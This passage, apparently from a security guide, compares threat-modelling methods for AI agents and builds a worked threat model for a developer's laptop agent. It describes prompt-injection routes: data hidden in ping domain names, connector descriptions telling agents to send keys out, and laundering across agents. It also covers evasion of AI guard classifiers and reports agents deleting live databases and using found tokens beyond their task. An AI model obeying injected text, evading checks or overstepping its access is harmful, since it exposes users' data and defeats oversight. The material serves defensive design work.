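An analyst can read an ordinary program's code and find every function that uses the network. The laptop's agent has a shell, so it can write a new program during the attack. If the developer blocks web requests, code pushes and chat replies, an injected instruction could still have the agent hide data in the domain name of a `ping` command, as happened with Claude Code, or save the documents in a folder that syncs automatically to a shared drive. The analyst can add both routes to the tree and still miss others.

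Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that a tree is only as complete as the analyst's knowledge and the threat catalogues they consult. They add that the structure makes gaps easier to fill, because a new technique has an obvious place in the tree. This helps once a technique is known, but not when an agent devises a new route while running on a user's laptop.

The incompleteness matters less if the developer chooses controls that don't depend on the list. Theft requires all three steps in the tree, so completely blocking any one of them prevents it. A list of forbidden commands blocks only the methods somebody thought of. Moving the documents to an account that the agent can't open blocks the second step, whatever command the agent uses. The tree is therefore better for choosing where to put a control than for estimating how many ways there are to bypass it.

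### STPA and accidents without an attacker

An attack tree can include an accident, but it gives little detail about the causes. In another of Van hamme and colleagues' examples, a developer asks the agent to cancel unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent leaves out the condition "unpaid" and cancels every old booking, including paid ones. The tree lists the cause as unexpected model behaviour, with a moderate likelihood.

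STPA looks more closely at causes. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it, and engineers use it for systems such as aircraft and self-driving cars. As *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains, it describes a system as a hierarchy of *controllers*, which send control actions to the processes below them and receive feedback. The analysis has four steps:

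1. Define the losses to avoid and the *hazards*, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions.
2. Draw the controllers, their actions and their feedback.
3. Find the *unsafe control actions*, meaning those that could create a hazard.
4. Work out what could cause each one.

The analyst also inverts each hazard to get a *constraint*. If the hazard is that an agent can delete live data, the constraint is that it must not be able to.

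In the deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course database, the loss is the students' work, and the hazard is that one command can delete both the live database and its backups. Grigorev controls the agent, the agent controls Terraform, and Terraform controls the systems at Amazon. The feedback includes Terraform's state file and the agent's explanation of its plan.

To find unsafe control actions, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses a checklist that asks what happens if an action is absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of order, prolonged or stopped early. Four of these apply clearly here:

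| Checklist entry | Unsafe control action | Cause | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | Grigorev halts Terraform partway, which leaves duplicates beside the live systems | Terraform started without its state file | Terraform must not run without the current state file |
| Incorrect | The agent deletes everything in the state file | The old file listed the live platform | The agent may delete only what it created during the task |
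| Out of order | The agent deletes the database before a separate backup exists | The same set-up managed the backups | No deletion until a copy exists that the agent can't reach |
| Absent | Grigorev doesn't stop the deletion | He shared the agent's assumption that it covered only duplicates | Approval must depend on a list of the affected systems, not on the agent's explanation |

Terraform and Amazon's systems both worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) makes the general point that a loss can occur even when every component works properly. STPA also leads an analyst to the missing state file, long before the deletion, whereas an analyst looking for an attacker would have had no reason to examine it. The constraints would work equally well if a stranger's text had led the agent to run the same command.

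STPA takes a lot of work. According to *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), a small system with five components and 20 control actions can produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios. An agent with a shell has a practically unlimited number of control actions, so an analyst would have to group them by effect, such as deleting, sending, spending and changing permissions, and analyse each group.

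Doshi, Hong and colleagues avoid this problem in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) by choosing an agent with a narrow job. It resolves calendar conflicts with three tools, which list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, and the agent emails a colleague to move the meeting and reveals the reason. They derive two rules for a program outside the model to enforce: an email must not contain event details that should be kept private from its recipient, and the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event.

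Doshi and colleagues checked the rules with Alloy, a tool that searches a formal model of a system for violations. Alloy quickly found leaks when the model lacked the rules, and found none in the sequences it searched when the rules were included. They tested a model rather than a working agent, and assumed that every piece of data has a correct privacy label. They also say that precise safety requirements are hard to write for general-purpose agents. On the example laptop, STPA can therefore produce a few constraints that hold for every task, such as protecting the backups, but it can't specify which email is the right one to send.

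### What the studies found

A controlled comparison would have separate teams apply different methods to the same agent, then test the agent to see which threats each team had missed. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues came closest to this in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (July 2026). They applied three methods to one small company's system, which uses language models to read customers' emails and write market reports. They compared the results with a list of ten common risks in language-model applications from OWASP, a non-profit security organisation, and nine of the ten were relevant.

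A framework based on STRIDE found three of the nine and missed prompt injection. Two methods designed around attacks on AI, ADMIn and ThreatFinderAI, each found four, including prompt injection. None of the three found *excessive agency*, which means giving a model more freedom or access than it needs. This omission is serious for an agent with full user permissions, because excessive access makes its other weaknesses much more dangerous.

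The study leaves open whether STRIDE itself can find prompt injection. The framework came with its own list of threats, which left out prompt injection, and other analysts have classed prompt injection as tampering. The researchers applied all three methods themselves and judged the results against a published list rather than successful attacks. They also cite older research which found that STRIDE is slow and that analysts using it overlook threats, so some of the misses may be unrelated to AI.

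Other studies show that STRIDE can sort known threats, which is easier than finding new ones. Huang and colleagues list 57 threats to the Model Context Protocol and the components around it. They took most of these from existing lists, then labelled 22 of the 57 as tampering, 16 as information disclosure, seven as denial of service, six as spoofing, five as elevation of privilege and one as repudiation. Some labels look arbitrary. For example, a tool with a deceptively similar name counts as tampering in one entry, while a tool that masquerades as a legitimate one counts as spoofing in another.

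Researchers also disagree about how well the six categories fit. *MCPThreatHive* (2026) reports that all 38 threats on another list fit into STRIDE, even though the method was not designed for attacks on a model's reasoning. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that many threats to agents fit but a substantial portion did not. *ASTRIDE* (2025) extends the six categories with threats specific to agents, such as prompt injection. The categories are broad enough that whether a threat fits depends largely on who sorts it. A perfect fit is therefore weak evidence that an analyst using STRIDE alone would have found the same threats.

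Aviv and colleagues used MAESTRO, a method written for AI agents, to identify 48 threats to Google's payment protocol. They rated eight of these as high risk in at least one type of deployment, then built working attacks for all eight on their own test system. Working attacks are stronger evidence than a match with a published list. They also checked their list's coverage against a separate method, STRIDE-GPT, but did not set out to test which method works better.

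*Securing Agentic AI* (2025), which also uses MAESTRO, claims that STRIDE and similar methods can't follow a threat through an agent's memory, planning and tools. It bases this claim on earlier literature rather than a direct test. An analyst can trace the whole path on an ordinary data-flow diagram, though STRIDE doesn't require it. Methods can also be combined. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) applies STRIDE to each element of a healthcare system with eight trust boundaries, then builds attack trees from the results.

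Shostack still uses his four questions to threat-model agents. He reads a Google paper on agent security as a high-level threat model that other developers can use as a template, adding the threats specific to their own systems. He would like it to state more clearly which precautions are Google's job and which are the customer's. His consulting firm takes a similar view in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption* (Dandy), though the firm also sells training in threat modelling.

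Seven developers at the company in Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues' study read the results, without applying the methods themselves, and rated ThreatFinderAI highest. The company's system was already reading emails from strangers, but one developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". Before adopting a method, the developers wanted templates, a short training session and a connection to their existing ticketing system.

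## What do the methods written for agents add?

Methods written for AI agents mainly remind analysts to consider poisoned memory, overloaded reviewers and attacks that pass through several tools, all of which are easy to overlook with a general checklist such as STRIDE. They help less with finding threats that nobody has listed, and there is little evidence so far that analysts who use them find more threats.

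These include both lists and methods, although people call nearly all of them "frameworks". A *list* names threats so that an analyst can check whether each one applies, while a *method* specifies what to draw, what to ask and in what order. OWASP's publications and MITRE ATLAS are lists. MAESTRO is a method that comes with long lists, and Christian Schneider's five-zone method borrows OWASP's. The formal framework from Siu and colleagues is a test that an analyst can apply to one action at a time.

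### OWASP's lists

OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 people. The definitions below mostly follow TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* and Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* (2025). In their launch article, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario name an incident for six of the ten entries.

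| Entry | What goes wrong | Incident |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent goal hijack | Malicious text changes what the agent is trying to do | EchoLeak |
| ASI02 Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a permitted tool in a harmful way | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | The agent leaks or misuses logins it has inherited | |
| ASI04 Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, prompt, plugin or other agent is compromised | GitHub's connector |
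| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code without isolation or review | AutoGPT |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | False information in memory affects later behaviour | Gemini's memory |
| ASI07 Insecure inter-agent communication | Forged messages mislead other agents | |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | One error or false signal spreads through linked agents | |
| ASI09 Human-agent trust exploitation | A confident explanation persuades someone to approve a harmful action | |
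| ASI10 Rogue agents | The agent acts against its intended purpose | Replit |

OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the companion taxonomy, describes 17 threats in more detail, with example attacks and precautions. To use it, an analyst needs only a rough description of the agent and the answers to six questions:

| Question | Threats to check if the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Does the agent decide its own steps? | Manipulated goals; misaligned or deceptive behaviour; actions nobody can trace |
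| Does it rely on stored memory? | Poisoned memory; false information that builds on itself |
| Does it act through tools or commands? | Tool misuse; privilege compromise; resource overload; unexpected code execution; abuse of agent protocols; supply-chain compromise |
| Does it rely on authentication? | Impersonation of a user or an agent |
| Does it need people to take part? | Overwhelmed reviewers; manipulated users |
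| Does it work with other agents? | Poisoned messages; rogue agents; people who exploit trust between agents |

The result is a list of the threats that apply, each linked to a set of precautions. For the example laptop, only the last answer is no, which leaves 14 of the 17 threats. The questions would rule out more threats for a chatbot without tools or memory. OWASP says that it follows no particular methodology here and recommends that readers choose one.

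STRIDE tends to miss threats such as overwhelming human reviewers. In OWASP's scenario, an injected prompt makes an expense-processing agent send thousands of minor approval requests, until the reviewers approve a large fraudulent one without reading it. STRIDE's denial-of-service category fits only loosely, because the reviewers are still available but have stopped paying attention.

Many of the people behind the lists have a commercial interest in agent security. Katz works for the security vendor Tenable, Sotiropoulos for the IT company Kainos and Del Rosario for the software company SAP. Several contributors work for companies that sell protection for agents, and an endorsement from the company HUMAN in OWASP's press release promotes its own product. Reviewers from NIST and the Alan Turing Institute provide some balance, but vendors still have little reason to tell readers that a threat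 is minor.

Critics often say that most entries restate known weaknesses. Briefly's *OWASP Flags Tool Misuse as Critical Threat for Agentic AI* notes that most of the original fifteen threats in OWASP's taxonomy also affect other systems built on language models, such as chatbots. OWASP partly agrees, describing its threats as either new or variations on existing ones.

The entries also overlap. OWASP's sample threat model for an office assistant covers 11 threats, and the examples for eight of them begin with indirect prompt injection. The eight differ mainly in what happens next, such as a false memory, a stolen file or a corrupted customer record. Listing these consequences separately is useful because each needs its own precautions, but an analyst who counts eight threats has found fewer than eight ways into the system.

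### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Some of the techniques come from real incidents and others from researchers' demonstrations. ATLAS copies the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of techniques for breaking into ordinary computer systems. Both group techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or taking data out. Each ATLAS technique has an identifier and a description, and many have case studies.

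ATLAS is most useful to an analyst who already has an attack path or an incident report. The analyst matches each step to a technique, reads how others have carried it out, and checks whether any existing safeguard would block or detect it. The output is a list of identifiers that another security team can look up, but it doesn't show where in the analyst's own system a technique would work. OWASP therefore lists ATLAS as further reading on general threats rather than as a way to model an agent.

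One ATLAS entry covers prompts that copy themselves. An email might instruct an assistant to include its text in every reply, so that the recipients' assistants read it and do the same. Someone using STRIDE could classify this as tampering, but none of STRIDE's six categories would lead them to look for text that spreads.

MITRE sells no security products, although companies that do can contribute techniques. Zenity, which sells security for agents, helped add several in 2025.

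### MAESTRO's seven layers

Ken Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, published on the Cloud Security Alliance's website. Huang runs the company DistributedApps.ai and co-chairs the alliance's working groups on AI safety. OWASP recommends MAESTRO in its taxonomy as a comprehensive extension of STRIDE, but Huang is a core contributor to that taxonomy, so the recommendation is not independent.

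The analyst sorts an agent's parts into seven layers and goes through a list of threats for each:

| Layer | What it covers | Example threat |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The AI model | A hidden backdoor in the model |
| 2. Data operations | Databases and documents the agent uses | Poisoned data |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Toolkits for building agents | Malicious code in a library |
| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The computers the agent runs on | An attacker moves from one compromised machine to others |
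| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | Private data leaks through a log |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls across all the other layers, including AI systems that act as guards | An attacker deceives the guard |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Applications, users and marketplaces around the agent | A misleading description of what an agent can do |

agentic-threat-modeling, an open project on GitHub, turns this into a ten-phase playbook. The analyst first supplies the system's purpose, its components and data flows, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and the important assets. The later phases cover identifying threats within and across layers, planning precautions, checking the source code where possible and recording the remaining risk. The output is a written threat model, and there is a 30-minute version for people who want only the essentials.

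Analysts can also open the playbook in Claude Code, which asks the questions and drafts much of the result. The project's developers warn that everything an analyst enters is sent to Anthropic, and that unofficial copies of the playbook may contain altered instructions. Running an altered copy with full user permissions carries the same risk as installing a malicious skill.

Layer 6 helps with the example laptop if an AI classifier approves the agent's commands. An analyst using STRIDE might draw the classifier as a safeguard and not examine it further. Huang lists evading an AI guard as a separate threat, which prompts the analyst to ask whether text that deceives the agent would also get past the classifier, as it did in the Friendly Fire attack.

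### Schneider's five zones

Schneider divides an agent into five zones: input surfaces, planning and reasoning, tool execution, memory and state, and communication between agents. The analyst starts with a description of the system's architecture and works through eight steps:

1. Place each component in a zone, and draw the data flows and trust boundaries.
2. List every point where an attacker could put content into each zone.
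3. Trace a specific attack from each entry point through the zones.
4. Draw an attack tree for each of the most dangerous paths.
5. Label the steps in the tree with the matching OWASP entries.
6. Choose controls, and match them to the requirements of AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents.
7. Ask what happens if each control fails or the attacker knows about it.
8. Check each type of session for the lethal trifecta, then check that the analysis covers MAESTRO's seven layers.

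The output is a set of attack trees that give a control, and the reason for it, at each important step. Schneider picks the goal at the top of a tree by writing it as a short story: as a certain attacker, I want to do something, so that I gain something. He writes these stories for the agents too, since each agent could misbehave by itself or an outsider could turn it against its user.

One of his examples is a malicious connector for a package manager (a program that installs code libraries). The connector's description contains an instruction for the agent to send the developer's keys to an outside address to "check credentials" whenever someone asks about the project's libraries. The agent also answers the question correctly, so the developer notices nothing. The theft works only if the developer installs the connector, its instructions reach the agent, the connector can open the keys,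 and the agent can contact the attacker.

In a variation, the connector is harmless when the developer approves it and changes later. An analyst who applies STRIDE to the original version would probably find nothing wrong. The usual precaution is to record a digital fingerprint of the connector's description and check that it still matches before each use. Schneider points out that this does not detect a connector that changes its behaviour but not its description, so the developer still needs a sandbox and limits on network access.

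Step 6 is mainly for companies that want a certificate, and a developer with one laptop can skip it. In May 2026, OWASP published a mapping between its Top 10 and the AIUC-1 standard, and flagged eight gaps in the standard. One gap, which remains, is the lack of a kill switch for a compromised agent. A company can use its attack tree to justify a control like this when no auditor asks for it.

Schneider uses the method in his own consulting work. His worked scenarios are invented, so they show how to follow the steps but not how many threats the method finds.

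### Judging an action by its context

Siu and colleagues start from the observation that a command isn't safe or dangerous in itself. "Delete file 13" is ordinary cleanup if the user asked for it and an attack if a stranger's web page did. To judge an action, an analyst therefore needs its *execution context*:

C = (p, Tr, M, E, S, G)

Here p is the user's request, Tr is the record of actions and results so far, M is the agent's memory, and E is the state of the systems around it. S is the set of people and processes currently logged in, and G is a map of who may access or send what. The analyst then checks four properties:

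- *Task alignment*: the request is allowed, and the work so far serves it.
- *Action alignment*: this particular action serves the request.
- *Source authorization*: the instruction came from someone in S, or the action serves the request anyway.
- *Data isolation*: G permits every flow of data the action causes.

The output is a verdict on the action and, if the action fails, the property it violates. For example, a cooking assistant that looks up the user's medical records when asked for recipe ideas fails action alignment, even though it has permission to open the records, is still working on recipes, and is not under attack. An analyst using STRIDE would tend to miss this because no access control has failed.

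The formula has a flaw, though. Let H mean that the action serves the request and U mean that all the instructions came from people or processes in S. The second property requires H, and the third requires U or H. Together they are

H ∧ (U ∨ H) = H,

so the third property never changes the verdict. Siu and colleagues say that all four are necessary, but as written, three would give the same results. An analyst can repair this by listing choices that only the user may make, such as which payment card to use, and requiring U for those.

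Some experimental evidence supports relying on action alignment. Siu and colleagues cite results from AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, in which two defences that they say approximate this check reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%. Defences that tried only to identify instructions or their sources reduced them by at most 28%. But the researchers sorted the defences into these groups themselves, and one of the two successful defences is a detector for injected text, which arguably belongs in the other group. The detector also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 69.0% to 41.5%.

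The researchers work at three American universities, and their paper doesn't promote a product. They based the framework on 87 papers and don't claim it covers every possible attack.

### Five tests

The ratings below are judgements based on how each list or method works.

| | Routes across several tools | Attacks that persist in memory | Harm without an attacker | Agent with the same permissions as its user | Would two analysts agree? |
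|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP's lists | Named, but the analyst has to trace them | Yes | Partly | Yes, as tool misuse | Doubtful |
| MITRE ATLAS | Only as separate steps | Yes | No | Yes | Probably, when naming a known technique |
| MAESTRO | Yes, if the analyst looks across layers | Yes | Partly | Partly; it treats excess permissions as a fault to fix | Doubtful |
| Schneider's five zones | Yes | Yes | Poorly | Yes | Depends on the attacks they think of |
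| Siu and colleagues' framework | Partly | Yes, if the source of each memory is known | Yes, in principle | Yes | Only if they agree on what serves the task |

The five zones work best for attacks that cross several tools because the analyst follows the attack from start to finish. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that checking actions separately can miss harm the actions cause together. For example, an agent might copy a sensitive file into a project folder and later open that folder to every user on the computer. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file.

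The methods written for agents are weakest on harm that involves no attacker. OWASP's taxonomy defines misaligned behaviour in one place as arising without malicious input and in another as the result of attackers exploiting the agent. Its example for an office assistant involves an attacker. MAESTRO can do better in practice. *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security firm Bishop Fox, applies it to an agent that books flights and considers what would happen if the agent bought a ticket for the right day in the wrong year because the fare was lower.

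STPA would have led an analyst to Grigorev's missing state file more directly than any of these methods. The formal framework would reject the deletion only if whoever judged the action knew what it would delete, and Grigorev did not know this even after reading the agent's reasoning.

When an agent has the same permissions as its user, the analyst's main difficulty is choosing the right entry. OWASP describes a confused deputy as an agent with higher privileges than its user, so someone analysing the laptop would mark that threat as not applicable. Tool misuse does apply, because OWASP defines it as abuse within the permissions the agent already has. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a vendor's summary of the entry on identity, argues that an agent without its own identity makes "true least privilege impossible". That is too strong, because a sandbox can restrict an agent even when it runs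 under the user's account.

The published examples suggest that two analysts might not classify the same incident the same way. In the Amazon Q incident, an attacker added an instruction to Amazon's coding assistant telling it to wipe the user's computer. OWASP's taxonomy puts this under supply-chain compromise, while the project's leaders put it under tool misuse in their article on the Top 10. The taxonomy also puts the Replit agent's deletion of a live database under supply-chain compromise, although its account of the case doesn't mention anyone tampering with a component. The leaders' article puts the deletion under rogue agents.

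MAESTRO's layers have the same problem. Huang originally listed tool misuse in layer 7, but Bishop Fox discusses it under layer 4. Bishop Fox also treats excessive permissions as a layer 6 problem in one example and a layer 4 problem in another. The threat numbers T16 and T17 can refer to different threats, because agentic-threat-modeling's *Threat Taxonomy* continues OWASP's original list of fifteen with its own T16 to T47, and OWASP has since added its own T16 and T17.

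If two analysts find the same threat but put it in different categories, the disagreement does little harm. It matters more when somebody skips a layer, counts threats to compare two systems, or uses software that covers only some of the categories.

For the example laptop, the five zones are the best starting point for finding attacks, with OWASP's lists as a check at the end. The developer would still need STPA, or at least its questions about unsafe actions, to cover accidents.

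### Use and validation

Organisations already use the lists. Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA refer to OWASP's work on agents in their own guidance. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, has an AI governance framework whose *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* links to six of the ten entries. This is weak evidence of quality, because an organisation can adopt a list without checking what it leaves out.

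Lists can also be the basis for automated tests. In *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2026) drew on OWASP's taxonomy for seven categories of risk and generated 120 attack scenarios for each, or 840 in all. They ran these on two agents, each with four models. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security. The reported failure rates don't indicate how often today's agents would fail, because the models are old and the researchers pushed the rates up by discarding scenarios that got no concerning response from a baseline agent.

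Several projects have built on MAESTRO. *AAGATE* (2025) presents a platform for governing agents that is designed around MAESTRO's layers, and *Securing Agentic AI* applies the framework to an agent that monitors networks. *Threat Modeling Google's A2A Protocol with the MAESTRO Framework* (Huang and Habler, 2025) applies it to a protocol that lets agents communicate. *ASTRIDE* extends STRIDE instead, and uses AI models to suggest threats from a picture of the data-flow diagram.

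The most practical of these tools is TITO, which scans an agent's source code. Leath and Huang (2026), in *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models*, tested it on a sample assistant with five tools. In about three seconds, it identified 24 assets, 169 data flows and nine threats, including an unchecked path from a chat message through the model to a shell. A developer can help keep the threat model current by setting TITO to run on every proposed code change and report only the threats that the change introduces.

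But Leath and Huang don't report how many threats TITO missed or how many of its alarms were false. They also write that every tool-using agent they scanned had critical findings, so a critical finding doesn't distinguish a careless design from a careful one. For one moderately complex agent, TITO produced 204 recommendations, which is more than most developers will read. TITO covers only layers 1 to 3, and Huang places tool misuse within those layers in one article and outside them in another.

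The best evidence for MAESTRO is the working attacks that Aviv and colleagues built against Google's payment protocol, though a careful analyst using STRIDE might have found the same threats.

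## What does a threat model of one such agent look like?

A threat model of the example laptop's agent, with work mail connected, leads to replacing it with two narrower agents. The change reduces the number of ways to steal data from 80 to 12, eight of which need the developer's approval. Most of the remaining risk comes from tasks that require an agent to read other people's text and open private files at the same time.

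In *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, Shostack (2024) says he worded his four questions loosely so that people could answer them with whatever diagram or list suits them. He adds that every threat model takes somebody's perspective. The threat model in this section takes the developer's, so a leaked private letter counts as a loss even if the employer wouldn't care.

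### What are we working on?

The developer is deciding what the agent may reach, so the threat model covers the laptop and the accounts connected to it. It leaves out the internal design of the company's code server, which another team runs. Shostack favours this kind of limit because a team is best able to address threats to the part it is working on.

The developer wants to protect five private stores: documents, keys and tokens, browser sessions, the company's source code and the mailbox. The agent can use these to reach the code server, the company website, a cloud storage account and the backups in it. Untrusted text arrives through web pages, repositories, chat and mail, and data can leave through web requests, code pushes, chat replies and mail.

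| Party | What they can already do | How far the developer trusts them |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Everything in the account | To mean well, but not to catch every mistake |
| Makers of the model, the harness and the operating system | Change the software; the model's maker also receives what the agent reads | To be honest, but not to ship flawless software |
| Colleagues | Send chat messages and mail, and review code | To mean well, though somebody may steal a colleague's chat account |
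| Strangers | Publish web pages and repositories, and send mail | Not at all |

Requests cross a trust boundary when they pass from the model to its tools, where the harness can check them. They cross another between the laptop and an online service, which checks only that the login is valid. A third boundary lies between the code server and the live website, where a colleague reviews each change. Text written by strangers also crosses a boundary when it enters the prompt, where no reliable check exists.

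The threat model also rests on six assumptions:

| Assumption | What follows if it is false |
|---|---|
| Any text the agent reads can steer it | The developer could manage with fewer controls |
| The makers of the model, the harness and the operating system are honest | No control on the laptop is reliable |
| No malware is running on the laptop | An attacker can open the files without using the agent |
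| The agent has no skills or plugins from strangers | Their authors are a further untrusted source |
| A colleague reviews code before the website publishes it | One bad push changes the live website |
| The developer will usually approve a harmful request that looks routine | Approval alone would protect many actions |

### What can go wrong?

Shostack chose this wording partly to avoid arguments about what counts as a threat. That helps here, because three of the ten entries involve no attacker.

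| Threat | Attacker? | Route | Damage | Can the developer undo it? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token theft | Yes | A web page leads the agent to put a token in a web request | The attacker logs in to the code server | They can cancel the token but not recover copied code | High |
| Account takeover | Yes | An email leads the agent to forward password-reset links | The attacker controls other accounts, including the one with the backups | Partly | High |
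| Malicious program | Yes | The agent runs a program from a downloaded repository | The program can open everything in the account | They can wipe the laptop and replace the keys, but stolen data is gone | High |
| Source code theft | Yes | Text in a repository leads the agent to send the code out | A stranger has the company's code | No | High |
| Theft of mail and documents | Yes | An email or chat message leads the agent to send private files in a reply | A stranger has the files | No | High |
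| Wrong deletion | No | The agent misjudges which folder or copy to delete | Documents, unsaved work or backups disappear | Only if a copy exists out of the agent's reach | High |
| Overreach | No | The agent finds a token and uses it to get past an obstacle | It changes or deletes something on a company system | Depends on the system | High |
| False memory | Yes | A web page leads the agent to save a false note | Later tasks go wrong, for example by using a false address | Yes, once somebody finds the note | Medium |
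| Sabotaged code | Yes | A web page or repository leads the agent to push code with a hidden flaw | The flaw reaches the website if the reviewer misses it | Usually, by restoring an earlier version | Medium |
| Wrong message | No | The agent forgets an instruction to wait, or includes a private detail | A colleague or customer reads something they shouldn't | No, but the harm is usually limited | Medium |

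The priorities depend on whether the developer could undo the damage and how much has to go wrong first. They aren't based on probabilities, because nobody has measured how often these things happen on an ordinary laptop. Another developer could reasonably rank some threats differently. For example, sabotaged code would be a high priority at a company without code review.

Four of the threats (token theft, account takeover, the malicious program and overreach) are serious largely because they let somebody, or the agent itself, use a login. But the agent rarely needs to read a login if somebody else can log it in.

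### What are we going to do about it?

Shostack lists four options for each threat: mitigate it, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it to somebody else. Elimination is the easiest here, because the agent has a lot of access that most of its tasks don't need.

IMDA advises against a single "all-powerful" agent and suggests several with narrow roles, such as one for scheduling and another for coding. The developer's work divides in a similar way:

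| | Agent A, for code | Agent B, for correspondence |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted sources | Web pages, repositories | Mail, chat |
| Private stores | Source code | Mailbox, documents |
| Outward channels | Web requests, code pushes | Mail and chat replies, each after approval |
| Leak paths | 2 × 1 × 2 = 4 | 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, all gated |

A leak path is gated if completing it requires the developer to approve an outgoing message. Before the change, there were 80 leak paths (4 sources × 5 stores × 4 channels), none of them gated. After the change, there are 12, four of them ungated.

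Taking away the original agent's keys and browser sessions would by itself reduce the count to 4 × 3 × 4 = 48. Splitting the remaining access between two agents reduces it further to 12, because a web page can no longer lead to stolen mail, and an email can no longer lead to stolen code. Sabotage routes fall from 20 to 2 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 6, and the number of stores an accident could damage falls from five to three.

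The four ungated paths all lead to the company's source code. If the login for Agent A's pushes works only for the company's private repositories, a push can't deliver code to a stranger, so only the two paths through web requests matter.

### Two assumptions behind the new count

The count assumes that neither agent holds keys or browser sessions. But an agent that can read a mailbox can use password-reset emails to get into other accounts, so the developer should have important accounts send reset messages to a separate address that Agent B can't open.

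It also assumes that the agents share no files. Suppose a customer emails a bug report, Agent B summarises it in a note, and Agent A reads the note and fixes the bug. Text from all four sources and data from all three stores can now reach Agent A, which has two ungated channels. The number of ungated paths rises from 4 to 24 (4 sources × 3 stores × 2 channels). Pasting the customer's email into Agent A's chat window creates part of the same problem, because Agent A then receives the customer's words as the developer's own request.

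Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed how a handover between agents can undo the protection each one has. They built a system of three agents that each used CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the work. A user asked the system to summarise job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack. One agent read the applicants' database, where the researchers had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. A second agent put the resulting summary into its request to a third, whose job was to send messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it sent the summary to Julie and also emailed it to the outside address.

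The researchers call this *boundary laundering*. They propose passing the instruction and the data separately. The receiving agent's planner receives "send this summary to Julie" but not the summary, and a program rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool. On the laptop, the developer could personally write the request to Agent A ("fix the crash when a date is missing") without the customer's wording. That takes a minute per bug and keeps the count at 12, as long as the developer's description doesn't repeat something false.

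### What each control removes

| Control | What it prevents or repairs | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A separate machine for Agent A | A malicious program or wrong deletion reaching the documents, mail or keys | Theft of the source code on that machine, or damage to it |
| Logins held outside the agents | Token theft, and overreach with a token the agent finds | Misuse of a login the agent may use, such as pushing bad code |
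| Limits on outgoing traffic | Most theft through web requests | Harm that needs no outward channel |
| A list of permitted recipients for Agent B | Mail and documents going directly to strangers | A wrong message to somebody on the list |
| Backups that neither agent can delete | Permanent loss after a wrong deletion | Theft |
| CaMeL for Agent B | New actions that text in an email asks for | False information within a permitted action |

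Agent A needs a shell, so an instruction to open only the source code would not be enough. The developer can run the agent in a virtual machine that contains only a copy of the code. Microsoft recommends running OpenClaw on a dedicated virtual machine or a separate computer that the owner treats as disposable. A second user account on the same laptop is a simpler option. It lets the operating system block Agent A from reading the developer's documents, but the two accounts still share a kernel. IMDA warns that programs can escape from containers, lightweight enclosures that also share the host's kernel.

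A disposable machine also helps against false memory, because the developer can delete the machine and start from a clean copy. Microsoft notes that OpenClaw users can back up the agent's working folder without its credentials, or a larger folder that includes them. Restoring the larger folder after an attack could bring back a token the attacker already has. Restoring a backup made after the agent saved a false note also brings back the note, so the developer should keep several dated copies.

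For logins, IMDA recommends *credential injection*. The agent sends its request with a placeholder where the token would go. A proxy, a separate program that handles outgoing traffic, replaces the placeholder with a real token from a secure store. The token should be short-lived and work only for the task. A web page can no longer lead Agent A to reveal the token, because the agent doesn't have it. The page can still lead the agent to push a harmful change through the proxy, so code review remains necessary.

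The same proxy can restrict where requests go. A short list of permitted addresses would suit an agent that only downloads software packages, but Agent A has to read pages that nobody can list in advance. The Frontier Model Forum describes a compromise in which the agent may automatically fetch only addresses that are already publicly indexed. This allows an ordinary help page but blocks the same address with a stolen token added to the end, because that address isn't indexed. An attacker could probably still leak a little information through the agent's choice among several public pages, but leaking a whole codebase that way would take a very long time.

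The agents must not be able to change any of these controls. IMDA's general rule is that an agent which can switch off its own traffic limits, logs or stop button "is not contained". No login available through the proxy should be able to delete the backups either.

### Checking what Agent B sends

Agent B's attack paths all end in a message that the developer has to approve. People approve most requests, including harmful ones, so the approval step also needs an automated check, which isn't subject to fatigue.

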